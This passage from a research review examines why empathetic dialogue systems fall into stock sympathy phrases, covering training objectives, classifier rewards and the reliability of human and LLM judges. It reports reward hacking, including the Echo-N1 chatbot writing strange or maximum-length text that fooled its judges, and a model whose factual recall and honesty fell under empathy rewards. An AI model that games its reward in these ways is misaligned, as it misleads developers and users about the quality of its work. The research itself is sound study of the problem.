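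Sabour, Zheng and Huang (2021), in *CEM*, added a third term to the training objective that gives less weight to frequent words. *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022) describes SEEK, whose objective has three classification losses along with the likelihood and frequency terms. Neither objective rewards a higher empathy level.

EmpHi is a partial exception because it uses a classifier that classifies replies. Chen and colleagues trained this classifier on Welivita and Pu's intent labels and used it to tag each human reply with an intent such as questioning, agreeing or sympathizing. EmpHi learns to predict which intent a human listener would choose and writes a reply with that intent. It can also copy words typical of the intent, such as "understand" for agreeing. By design, the classifier does not use the speaker's message,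 but it only supplies labels, so training does not reward EmpHi for writing a more sympathetic reply. EmpHi produced more distinct replies than six of the other eight systems.

Lee and colleagues list empathy classifiers among the evaluation measures for EmoCause. One part of EmoCause, described in *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes* (2021), was trained to write a situation to fit an emotion label such as "grateful", a task that involves no replies to score. The survey doesn't describe the training objectives of KEMP or CARE, so those cases are less certain. But the original system, MoEL, CEM and SEEK are enough to show that formulaic replies can arise without a reward for empathy.

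### How likelihood training concentrates on common phrases

The way a system chooses its words can make a stock phrase much more common without any change in training. Suppose 10 per cent of human listeners answer bad news with "I'm so sorry to hear that", and each of the rest writes something that nobody else writes. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would give the stock phrase a probability of 10 per cent and every other reply a tiny one. A system that outputs the most probable reply would then write the phrase every time, while one that samples from the probabilities would write it one time in ten. Lee and colleagues don't report which method each system used.

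Training can also make replies more formulaic. In *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, Jiang and Monz (2019) link generic replies to overconfident models and find that the usual likelihood loss favours frequent words. Sabour and colleagues saw the same problem in early experiments on EmpatheticDialogues, where models drifted towards safe replies such as "I am sorry to hear that" and "Oh no that is awful".

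Sabour and colleagues also report how often the most common three-word sequences appear, including "Oh no that" in at least 67 per cent of replies. These figures are hard to use as evidence because the caption attributes them to the training set and the text attributes them to model responses. The percentage also looks too high for either, since 13 of the dataset's 32 emotions are positive and few people answer good news with "Oh no".

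Their remedy was the frequency penalty that Jiang and Monz had proposed. Each word $i$ gets a weight

$$w_i = 1-\frac{\mathrm{RF}_i}{\max_j \mathrm{RF}_j}$$

where $\mathrm{RF}_i$ is the word's share of all words in the training text. The most frequent word has a weight of 0, and very rare words have a weight close to 1. Training then minimizes the ordinary likelihood loss plus 1.5 times a second copy of it that uses these weights.

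A short calculation shows why this might not be enough. If human listeners choose word $i$ next with probability $q_i$, the combined loss is lowest when the model's probability is proportional to $q_i(1+1.5\,w_i)$. Relative to a rare word, the most frequent word's odds fall to 1/2.5, or 40 per cent of what they were. But "sorry" is much less frequent than "I" or "that". If it were a twentieth as common as the most frequent word, its odds would fall by only 3 per cent. The penalty mostly affects ordinary function words, which specific replies need as well. (Sabour and colleagues also rescale the weights to average 1, which changes little because most words in a vocabulary are rare.)

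CEM still had the fewest distinct replies of the nine, and SEEK, which has the same penalty, had the fourth fewest. Lee and colleagues didn't test either system without the penalty, so the penalty may have helped a little. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) keeps CEM's objective but raises the penalty's weight from 1.5 to 2.0, which by the same calculation would cut the odds of "sorry" by just over 3 per cent.

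Formulaic sympathy phrases can also appear where they don't fit. *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation* (2023) includes sample replies to a speaker who says a train ride was frightening and they hate travelling in fast vehicles. CEM answered, "I am glad you are okay." KEMP wrote, "I am sure you will not have any time to get out of it", and EmpHi asked what kind of car the speaker had. CEM's reply is generic, and the other two are more unusual but show no better understanding.

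Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they applied their intent classifier to MIME's replies to sad messages. MIME mostly sympathized, while human listeners also asked questions, acknowledged feelings and agreed. The classifier's training examples came largely from Welivita and Pu's phrase search, but that matters less when the aim is to count such phrases. Chen and colleagues suggest that MIME and similar systems respond only to the speaker's emotion and don't model the different ways a listener might respond. They didn't test this explanation separately from the other changes in EmpHi.

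### A program with two replies

Lee and colleagues describe an imaginary program that checks whether a message sounds positive or negative and then answers "I'm happy to hear that" or "I'm sorry to hear that". In the usual evaluation, researchers collect single exchanges and distribute them among several judges. Each judge would find the program's reply fluent, relevant and sympathetic, and nobody would notice that it had only two replies unless someone counted the distinct ones.

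This program was never trained, but if "I'm sorry to hear that" counts as a strong emotional reaction, as a literal reading of EPITOME's codebook suggests, it would reach the top level on that mechanism after every piece of bad news. A system can therefore repeat a phrase and score high without receiving a classifier reward.

Human ratings of single replies are also unstable. When Majumder and colleagues evaluated MIME, people rated its empathy at 3.87 out of 5 and MoEL's at 3.71. When Chen and colleagues retrained both systems from the published code and recruited new raters, MIME scored 2.89 and MoEL 3.18. This reversal supports the complaint in Lee and colleagues' survey that other researchers can't reproduce a single empathy score.

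### A template of moves in large language models

The systems in the survey date from 2018 to 2022, and those whose size Chen and colleagues report have about 20 million parameters or fewer. Large language models write much longer and more varied sympathetic replies, but these can still follow a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied the order of tactics in replies from six models. They defined ten tactics that a reader can mark in a text: emotional expression, empowerment, validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal, self-disclosure, advice, assistance and questioning. Emotional expression includes "I'm so sorry to hear that", and reappraisal means encouraging the seeker to see the situation differently.

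In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered 101 support-seeking posts from Reddit, and 27 people with a background in psychology wrote 290 replies to such posts. Human coders marked which phrase served which tactic, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The second study used newer versions of the models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, on 1,000 posts. Its human replies were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words, and another language model marked the tactics.

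Each reply becomes a string of letters, one per tactic, with P for paraphrasing, V for validation, X for emotional expression, E for empowerment, A for advice, I for information and R for reappraisal. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe patterns in these strings with regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Their shortest pattern is

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The caret marks the start of the reply. A question mark makes the preceding item optional, square brackets allow any of the letters inside, and a plus sign allows one or more of them in any order. A matching reply may open with an emotional expression, continues with paraphrasing, validation or both, may add another emotional expression or some empowerment, and then moves on to advice, information or more paraphrasing. Longer versions add up to two rounds of `[VXER]+` followed by `[AIP]+`.

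The two replies given earlier as an example of a response template, one about the postponed surgery and one about the layoff, both match the pattern of validation, paraphrasing and advice (VPA), though they share hardly any wording. "I'm so sorry to hear that. How are you feeling?" doesn't match, because it is an emotional expression followed by a question. A system that sent this reply to every seeker would be as repetitive as possible and still have a match rate of zero. The pattern and the count of distinct replies therefore measure different kinds of formula, and evidence that a system is formulaic by one measure is not evidence that it is formulaic by the other.

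The table gives the percentage of replies that match at least one of the five patterns. A shorter pattern counts only if it covers the whole reply. The last column shows how much of each matching reply the pattern covers.

| Study | Writer | Replies that match (%) | Share of a matching reply covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writers with a psychology background | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2 | 84.8 |
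| 1 | Llama 3.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| 2 | Reddit commenters | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| 2 | Llama 3.3 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| 2 | Qwen3 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues built the patterns from the first study's data, so the second study is the fairer test. The gap between models and people is larger in the second study, partly because 68 per cent of the Reddit commenters described their own experiences, compared with 17 per cent of the human writers in the first study and none of the models. The patterns don't include self-disclosure, so a comment that opens with the commenter's own story can't match. In the first study, the models were also told to write 100 to 150 words as a peer supporter, while the human writers were told to reply as a close friend at any length.

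Marking errors are another concern in the second study. The marking model agreed only moderately with the human coders on the first study's replies, with an average F1 score of 0.70. Some mistakes would do no harm, because the opening of the pattern can be either paraphrasing or validation.

Gueorguieva and colleagues recruited 500 people to rate the first study's replies for empathy on a five-point scale, without telling them who had written each one. The models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20 and the human writers' replies 3.71. Each person rated only four to eight replies, probably too few to notice the pattern. The researchers don't report whether replies that matched the pattern scored higher than those that didn't, so it is unclear whether people liked the template itself.

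### Where the template could come from

Gueorguieva and colleagues conclude that the models must have learned the template from people, since some people write this way. The first study partly supports them. Each model used the tactics in nearly the same order of frequency as the human writers (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). But simple imitation doesn't explain why the models matched the template at a rate of 60 to 90 per cent, when the rate was 40 per cent among writers with a psychology background and 6 per cent on Reddit.

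Choosing the most probable next move each time could have this effect, just as it makes a common phrase more common. Preference training could too, because it would favour replies like these if the people whose choices guide it share the taste of the 500 raters. Testing this would require comparing each model with its version from before preference training, which Gueorguieva and colleagues didn't do. They interpret the similarity between model families as a sign that differences in training had little effect on the template, but the families may have had similar training.

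The developers of these models may have included some measure of empathy in training without publishing it. However, a reward for EPITOME's total score would not encourage this template. Advice and information add nothing to that score, yet 89 to 99 per cent of the model replies in the first study gave advice. The most efficient reply under that reward would contain a warm phrase, an interpretation and a question about the seeker's feelings, but only 5.9 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 10.9 per cent of Llama 3.1's and 0.9 per cent of Qwen2.5's contained such a question.

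Generic questions may therefore be a more specific sign of a classifier reward than apologies. A model rewarded on EPITOME's explorations could gain a point by adding "What happened?" to every reply, whereas ordinary training seems to produce apologies without many questions. Jaques and colleagues' chatbot asked a question every turn when its reward included questions and it had no KL penalty, which shows that such a reward can have this effect.

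This is a hypothesis, and several things count against it. The models wrote one reply of limited length to a stranger's post, and the seeker couldn't answer. They might ask many more questions in conversation. Human listeners in EmpatheticDialogues also ask questions often, so a system could learn the habit from them without any reward. PAL asked too many questions, but its rewards didn't use EPITOME's explorations, and it learned from counselling dialogues, where questions are normal. Comparing question rates in multi-turn conversations between systems trained with and without an exploration reward would test this.

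### What a classifier reward can account for

Likelihood training and a classifier reward can both contribute to the same stock phrase. Under the optimization formula, the reward multiplies the odds the starting model gives the phrase. If the reward triples those odds, a model that began with the phrase in 20 per cent of its replies would end at 43 per cent, and one that began at 60 per cent would end at 82 per cent. The reward adds about 22 percentage points in both cases, but a researcher who examined only the finished systems would find one nearly twice as formulaic as the other and might attribute the difference to the classifier.

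The starting models in the published experiments were probably formulaic. EmPO's starting model opened its replies in very few different ways after ordinary fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues. EmpRL's T5 was trained on the same dataset, so it could have learned a reply such as "I know what you mean" before the reward was applied. The apologies in PAL's printed conversations could also predate its reward training. Changes are easier to attribute to reinforcement learning when researchers measured the model before and after it. Variety fell in PARTNER and rose in EmpRL, so the effect may depend on the design of the reward and not just on the presence of a classifier.

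## Where classifier scores and human judgments disagree

Whether an empathy classifier overrates stock replies depends on whose judgments its scores are compared with. An apology may satisfy a rater who reads it once, even if it annoys someone who has read it thirty times.

### Four kinds of human judge

A crowd worker usually reads one message and one reply, then answers a few questions about them. "I'm so sorry to hear that" easily gets a good rating because it is warm, polite and on topic. The worker can't tell that the same system sent it to everyone else.

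Trained experts can be stricter, but only where their codebook is. An expert following EPITOME should count the apology as an emotional reaction but rate "What happened?" as a weak exploration.

Seekers know what they wrote and what they hoped to hear. Some will accept a formulaic reply from a stranger, while others will notice that a reply to their long account of a postponed operation mentions none of the details. The limited evidence suggests that seekers judge replies leniently.

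Only people who regularly use the same system can notice that it repeats itself. The closest evidence on such users is a six-week study of a coaching chatbot, but it didn't test a fixed phrase.

### Experts, crowd workers and language models

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of the same conversations by experts, crowd workers and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets and used each dataset's own questions, 21 in all. The experts were three communication scholars who co-wrote the paper, and all three answered every question. Gemini's prompt included three examples with expert scores. For EPITOME, the researchers used Reddit exchanges with the original annotators' labels, one per exchange.

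The table shows their agreement on EPITOME's three mechanisms as weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level one. The first column gives the median kappa across the three pairs of experts, and the other comparisons with experts use the median expert rating.

| Mechanism | Expert and expert | Experts and crowd | Experts and model | Crowd and model |
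|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Kumar and colleagues set their threshold for high agreement at 0.58, the median agreement between experts across all 21 questions. Agreement between crowd workers and experts reached that threshold on only one question, emotional reactions, where a stock phrase can earn the top level. Both groups can easily see whether a reply mentions warmth. Replacing crowd labels with expert labels would therefore do little to lower a stock phrase's score for emotional reactions, because the definition favours the phrase.

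Experts and crowd workers differ more on interpretations and explorations than on emotional reactions. One reply asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The crowd worker called it a strong exploration, but all three experts called it weak because it was superficial and pushed the work of support back onto the seeker. Over the whole EPITOME sample, crowd workers found strong interpretations in 50 per cent of conversations and experts in 20 per cent.

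The classifier learns from crowd labels like these. If the labels are too high for generic questions and vague expressions of understanding, the scores of a classifier that reproduces them perfectly will be too high as well. The sample is small, though, and Kumar and colleagues deliberately included conversations with very high and very low crowd scores, so the gap may be smaller in the full dataset.

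Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one dataset of conversations about trouble at work, at least one crowd worker credited the reply with validation or understanding in 48 per cent of the cases where the experts judged it dismissive. Three crowd workers typically rated each conversation, so we would expect this figure if each of them made that judgment about one time in five. No two experts disagreed in this way.

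Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers credit what the writer seems to intend, on the principle that "it's the thought that counts." This is a sensible way to read a note from a friend. But when a system has been trained to write apologies because they score well, readers are crediting an intention that wasn't there.

Expert judgments are also an imperfect standard. Kumar and colleagues describe the experts' agreement as a lower bound because the experts had a brief overview of each framework but no joint training. Training can make people apply a rule more consistently without making the rule a better measure of understanding.

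Low agreement between readers also limits how well anyone can test a classifier. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two readers' ratings of the same replies, then even a perfect measure of what the readers have in common can correlate with the average of $k$ readers by at most

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

Weighted kappa of this kind is close to such a correlation, so the expert figures give a rough upper limit on a classifier's correlation with expert ratings. For interpretations, the limit is 0.54 with one expert and 0.74 with three. For explorations, it is 0.87 and 0.95. A developer who finds a correlation of 0.5 between a classifier's interpretations scores and one expert's ratings may have a nearly perfect classifier or a poor one that shares the expert's habits. The formula may also explain why Gemini agreed with the median expert on interpretations better than the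 experts agreed with each other, since the median of three ratings is steadier than a single rating.

Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60 over all 21 questions, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed similarly. An LLM judge can therefore rate more strictly than a crowd worker, but the result may depend on the prompt. Jisun used two LLM judges to rate replies from three models and found good agreement on affective empathy (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.84) but poor agreement on cognitive empathy (−0.02 to 0.44). Like the human experts, the judges agreed more on warmth than on understanding.

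### How the recipient rates the reply

In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, people described a difficult situation, received a written reply and rated how understood, validated or cared for it made them feel. On the six questions with such ratings, the crowd workers' median agreement with the recipients was 0.33. The experts' was 0.11, so their judgments were almost unrelated to how the recipients said they felt.

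Recipients may value something that the experts' criteria miss, such as someone taking the trouble to answer. But Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowd workers might also agree because both give generous ratings out of politeness. In either case, stricter expert labels would help a classifier reject generic replies, but recipients might not feel better understood. Recipients would probably rate many stock phrases favorably, although the study didn't rate such phrases separately.

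### Automatic evaluators and readers' choices

People use rating scales differently, so some researchers ask only which of two replies is more empathetic. For each question in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and a non-empathetic answer of similar length and content, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral one. Three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers ranked the answers by median rating and checked whether automatic evaluators ranked them the same way.

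| Evaluator | Agreement with readers' ordering (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 77.9 |
| Best of four purpose-trained evaluators | 78.0 |
| SocioT Warmth, an earlier warmth score | 31.2 |

The purpose-trained evaluators learned from about 45,000 texts, including counselling answers and essays about news articles. SocioT Warmth's scores conflicted with the readers' judgments more often than they matched them, so this measure of warm language misses most of what readers mean by empathy. The EPITOME classifier was not among the evaluators.

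These comparisons are also easier than telling a stock apology from a specific reply. A stock apology would probably beat both a deliberately unsympathetic answer and a short neutral one, so an evaluator could agree with readers 80 per cent of the time without being able to make that distinction. The researchers found that the GPT and Gemini judges were less reliable when the differences were subtle.

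Agreement percentages can mislead in another way. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ER-EDF*, built a system that chooses a strategy for regulating a speaker's emotion before it replies, and validated three automatic metrics against people's choices between pairs of replies. The simplest metric looks up each word in a list that gives it one weight for concern about others ($\phi_{\text{emp}}$) and another for personal distress ($\phi_{\text{dist}}$). For a reply $y$ of $N$ words, the basic score is

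$$S(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\phi_{\text{emp}}(w_i)-\phi_{\text{dist}}(w_i)\big)$$

with words outside the list counting as zero. This basic score ignores the other speaker's words, although the full metric subtracts something for repetition, excessive length and a poor fit with the context.

The word-list metric agreed with people's choices 68.5 per cent of the time, but the size of its preference was almost unrelated to those choices, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) of 0.035. This could happen if people preferred the same system in most pairs. In a separate comparison, people preferred the new system to its baseline about 81 per cent of the time. If the validation used similar pairs, a metric that always chose the new system would agree with people more often than any of the three metrics did. The best of the three, which compares only the emotional words in two texts,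 agreed 75.5 per cent of the time and had a tau of 0.22, so it captured part of what people responded to.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues also report a clear case in which a score ranked replies differently from human reviewers. They generated two new replies for each turn in two collections of spoken dialogue. The first set explicitly emphasized support, validation and concern. Because such replies might become formulaic, the researchers made a second set that continued the conversation naturally with proportionate empathy. Nine reviewers then listened to 77 of the dialogues and ranked the two new replies and the original line.

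| Dialogues | Reply | Automatic empathy score | Ranked first by reviewers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted two-person conversations (IEMOCAP) | Natural | 0.628 | 50.9 |
| | Emphatic | 0.655 | 41.6 |
| Scenes from the sitcom *Friends* (MELD) | Natural | 0.644 | 37.7 |
| | Emphatic | 0.690 | 51.3 |

The emphatic replies scored higher in both collections, but the reviewers preferred them only for the sitcom. Jin, Zhang and colleagues suggest that emotions unfold over many turns in the longer conversations, so a reply that keeps up with the conversation suits them better. In quick sitcom exchanges, an explicit acknowledgement stands out. The reviewers heard only 55 dialogues from the first collection and 22 from the second, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, these results support the idea that people sometimes prefer less overt sympathy than the highest-scoring replies contain.

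### Generic replies that readers preferred

*EmoStance* (Jin, Ge and Tian, 2026) provides the opposite case. Its system predicts the emotional stance the next speaker should take and steers a fixed language model towards it. They trained it on EmpatheticDialogues, with emoji labels as hints about stance. An automatic check flagged 41.9 per cent of its replies as generic. Twenty people compared its replies with those of seven other systems built on the same language model, without knowing which system wrote each reply.

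The last column below leaves out ties and cases in which the reader found both replies bad.

| Compared system | Its replies flagged as generic (%) | Readers who preferred EmoStance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified language model | 2.3 | 54.4 |
| Same model, told to be empathetic | 0.6 | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 26.3 | 62.6 |
| Sotolar and colleagues' method (EmPO) | 14.1 | 58.1 |
| CASE | 47.3 | 78.4 |
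| APTNESS | 0.2 | 73.5 |
| Sibyl | 17.4 | 42.6 |

Only EmoStance's wins over CASE and APTNESS were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results don't follow how often each system's replies were flagged as generic. APTNESS produced almost no flagged replies and lost clearly, while CASE produced the most and also lost. Readers didn't mark EmoStance down for being flagged eighteen times as often as the unmodified model.

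EmoStance did best when readers judged which reply used the concrete context more specifically, winning 101 comparisons and losing 32 (75.9 per cent). It won 73.5 per cent of comparisons on which reply would make the speaker feel more seriously responded to. But when asked which reply was more template-like, excessive, didactic or otherwise problematic, readers chose EmoStance 62 times and the other system 51 times, a difference that could be due to chance. So people can find a reply more specific to the conversation without finding it less formulaic.

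Part of the conflict comes from the automatic check, which flags replies that match a fixed list of patterns or contain at most four tokens. It would count "Is he awake?" as generic after a message about a father in surgery, although that reply fits few other messages. Jin, Ge and Tian still accept that the high rate of flagged replies reflects a real tendency to use safe, short or formulaic phrases. They also pool the specificity results across all seven opponents, so some of EmoStance's success may come from comparisons with weak opponents.

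The generic flag isn't an empathy score, so the study can't show whether EPITOME would have agreed with the readers. But it does weaken the assumption that readers always think less of a reply that uses a formula. A stock opening may do little harm if the rest of the reply, or even its timing and tone, fits the conversation.

### A higher score that readers couldn't confirm

An adjustment to Qwen's activations raised its emotional-reactions score by about 26 per cent of the gap between its scores on emotional and neutral prompts. Jisun tried to check whether human readers noticed the change. GPT-4o, as a judge, gave higher affective ratings as the adjustment increased, but the second LLM judge did not.

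Six volunteers then compared pairs of replies. Jisun had written sixteen of the pairs to differ in a known way, as a calibration test, and the other eight paired a normal Qwen reply with an adjusted one. The volunteers gave the intended answer in 23 of 42 calibration judgments, where guessing would produce about 21. On the Qwen pairs, they agreed with each other slightly less than expected by chance (alpha = −0.08) and showed no consistent preference for either version.

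The classifier score rose and the panel detected no change, but this doesn't establish that the two disagree, because the panel also missed differences that Jisun had built into the calibration pairs. Jisun therefore calls the human-perceived change unmeasurable with this panel, not zero, and recommends a larger or trained panel.

### Accuracy as an omitted value

People also want things from a reply that empathy scales don't measure, such as accuracy. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every situation improved its answers to counselling questions, as judged by an LLM, but lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. The effect varied, with Llama's accuracy on school mathematics rising from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent.

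The researchers also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning with an empathy-focused reward and extra terms for length and quality. Its empathy improved, while its factual recall and honesty about its own beliefs declined. This is close to the predicted pattern, in which the score rises while something it doesn't measure gets worse. But this was a single run, and the paper's main finding is that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations without added warmth can damage accuracy as much as warm training does. Part of the decline may therefore have come from the training itself rather than the empathy reward.

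### When people want the formula

After a death, people say "I'm sorry for your loss" because everyone knows what it means, and that familiarity is part of what makes the phrase suitable. It acknowledges the loss without requiring a response from the bereaved person, who may not want to explain what happened. A more specific condolence can do worse if it assumes a closeness that doesn't exist or gets a detail wrong, as PAL's apology for a "week-long struggle" did.

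Liu and Sundar (2018), in *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?*, ran two experiments with a chatbot that gave medical information about a sensitive personal problem. Participants read a conversation with the chatbot in one experiment and talked to it themselves in the other. They preferred versions that expressed sympathy or empathy to one that gave only unemotional advice, especially if they initially doubted that machines could have social abilities. Because the experiments compared sympathy with no sympathy, they support adding an apology to bare advice, but they don't show that an apology is better than a reply that engages with the details.

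The credit readers give a stock phrase may also depend on whether they know who wrote it. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI-written replies helped people feel heard, but less so when the replies were labeled as AI-written. If readers value a stock phrase for the thought behind it, they should value it less once they know that no person wrote it.

The case against stock phrases starts from the difference between offering condolence and showing empathy. Zhou and Jurgens (2020), in *Condolence and Empathy in Online Communities*, built one model to detect condolence in Reddit comments and another to estimate how much empathy the condolence expressed. The empathy model drew on appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate their circumstances. On this approach, "I'm so sorry for your loss" is plainly a condolence but says little about what the loss means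 to the person grieving. EPITOME's emotional-reactions scale doesn't separate condolence from empathy.

The invented example of over-optimization assumed that readers value specific replies twice as highly as stock ones. Liu and Sundar's results support rating a reply with a sympathetic phrase above one without, and the reviewers of the longer IEMOCAP conversations gave some support for rating a proportionate reply above an emphatic one. No study described here measures the gap between a stock reply and a specific reply to the same message using both EPITOME scores and ratings from the person who received them. Without that measurement, the point at which training starts to make replies worse is unknown. That point would also vary by situation, since the gap could be close to zero in a condolence card and large in the third conversation with a counselling system.

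### Repeated conversations and behaviour

The coaching study, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. Three versions of a WhatsApp chatbot, all using GPT-4o, encouraged inactive people to exercise. One was told not to be empathetic, another kept the model's usual manner, and a third looked for cues such as self-criticism and answered with strategies that health professionals use for those cues. Participants talked to the chatbot every two days for up to six weeks and switched versions every week.

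The unempathetic version scored lower on EPITOME, but participants barely noticed the difference. On average, they rated that version 4.62 for "empathetic", the standard one 4.79 and the most empathetic one 4.96, with margins of error of about 0.8. Systems can therefore differ in classifier score by an amount that users hardly notice, even when the same people try all of them.

Average step counts, confidence and intention to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between versions. The unempathetic chatbot had the highest average for intention (4.36 out of 5, against 4.23 for the most empathetic version) and for usefulness (4.06 against 3.87). Step counts rose during the study for users of every version.

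The evidence that empathy helped comes from changes over time. Participants' ratings of their intention to follow the advice ($p=0.031$) and their confidence in doing so ($p=0.047$) each gained 0.011 points per day with the most empathetic version, relative to the unempathetic one. Over 42 days, that would add up to nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that empathy can affect motivation even when people don't consciously notice it.

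Participants changed versions weekly, so the day count measures time in the study, not time with one version. The empathetic version therefore compared better in later weeks than in earlier ones, which could reflect lasting effects of the other versions. Neither result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing the study's four check-in measures, and only 13 of the 33 people who started provided usable data. The study also varied the overall level of empathy and fitted the third version's wording to what each user had said, so it can't show whether a stock phrase such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" improves outcomes.

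With repeated use, ratings of the chatbot's empathy rose by about 0.24 points a week ($p=0.053$), while interest in the conversations fell slightly ($p=0.104$), so there was no sign that participants tired of its sympathy. But 16 of the 33 participants left before trying all three versions, and anyone who had tired of the chatbot would have been more likely to leave. A better test would randomly assign users of one system to receive either the same opening apology in every session or a differently worded one each time, and track how many people stop replying as well as the ratings of those who stay.

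## Rewards designed to require more than the right wording

A developer who wants to use an empathy score as a reward without getting the same apology after every message has to make one of the optimization argument's four premises false. Most published designs target the premise that the same wording scores well in every conversation, because making the score depend on the seeker's message removes the easiest way to exploit the reward.

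### Scoring a reply against the wrong message

One direct approach scores each reply twice, once with the message it answers and once with messages from other seekers, and rewards only the difference:

$$r_{\text{swap}}(x,y)=s(x,y)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(x'_k,y)$$

Here $s(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ after message $x$, and $x'_1,\dots,x'_K$ are the other seekers' messages. PARTNER's mutual-information term was designed to reward the same dependence using a language model's probabilities.

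Take the two replies about the postponed surgery. Reply A was "I'm so sorry to hear that. How are you feeling?", and reply B mentioned the delay and the children. Suppose a scorer that does use the message gave them these invented scores:

| Message paired with the reply | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed surgery (the true message) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Layoff | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Promotion | 0.2 | 0.2 |

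If the swapped message is about the layoff, reply A earns 0 and reply B earns 1.2. If it is about the promotion, reply A earns 1.8 and again scores higher than reply B. The swapped messages therefore have to come from people in similar trouble. Sotolar and colleagues took their mismatched replies from conversations with the opposite emotion, which is closer to the promotion case.

In the earlier invented example, training on the ordinary score at a $\beta$ of 0.5 raised stock replies from 20 to 74 per cent. With a swap reward of 1.2 for specific replies and 0 for everything else, the same formula gives 73 per cent specific replies and 7 per cent stock ones, and mean human value is 3.27 instead of 2.40. The remaining fifth are "other" replies, because an apology and a curt answer now earn the same reward, although readers preferred the apology. Subtracting only a fraction $\lambda$ of the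 swapped score keeps some credit for warmth, and reply B still scores higher than reply A when $\lambda$ exceeds one third.

None of this works if the scorer ignores context. The two terms then cancel, every reply gets a reward of about zero, and the best policy is the starting model. Training could do worse than that, because group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, often divides each reply's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. When the rewards differ only by noise, that division magnifies the noise. EPITOME's emotional-reactions network would probably have this problem, since replacing the prompt with a placeholder barely changed its results in Jisun's test.

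A system could also earn the swap reward by repeating details from the user's message. A scorer that counts paraphrase as understanding would rate "So your father's surgery was postponed again, and you have to tell your kids tonight" highly as a reply to the message it paraphrases, but not as a reply to any other.

### Teaching the reward model to notice a mismatch

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used swapped messages to train a reward model rather than to compute the reward. They wanted to build a companion chatbot on Qwen3-32B that sounded like a person. Part of its reward was 1 if a judge model classified the reply as human-written and 0 otherwise. When they used leading commercial language models as judges, the reward kept rising while the chatbot wrote strange text that the judges misclassified as human. The team collected those outputs as "hard negatives" and trained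 two judges of their own.

One judge takes only the reply as input. The other also takes the conversation, and its training data included pairs of dialogues in which the researchers had swapped the final user turns but left the replies in place.

| Judge | Accuracy on the test set (%) | Accuracy on hard negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 43.7 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7 | 32.3 |
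| Own judge, reply only | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Own judge, with context | 89.5 | 31.3 |

Using the reply-only judge as the reward in reinforcement learning led to severe reward hacking, in which the chatbot pursued natural-sounding language and neglected logical consistency. Zhang and colleagues found only the judge with context usable, even though it did poorly on the hard negatives and looked like the worse choice. This is direct evidence that training exploits a context-blind reward in emotional conversation, and that a fixed test set can rank reward models in the wrong order. However, the reward measured human-likeness, and people often write "I'm so sorry to hear that", so there is no clear reason such a judge would reject the phrase.

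A separate empathy reward in the same system makes the chatbot slower to find shortcuts. A judge infers what the user seems to need from the conversation and compares the chatbot's reply with a mediocre reference reply that Gemini wrote. The chatbot earns credit only if its reply is better. Zhang and colleagues also tried a conventional reward model that outputs a single number, and the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length. The preferred replies in that model's training data had tended to be longer. Scoring against a reference postponed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and an all-or-nothing reward also delayed it, but neither change prevented it.

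After training, Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations (46.7 per cent). The untrained model succeeded in none, and Doubao 1.5 Character, a much larger commercial system, succeeded in 13.3 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the reference replies and judged the conversations, so the result partly reflects its preferences.

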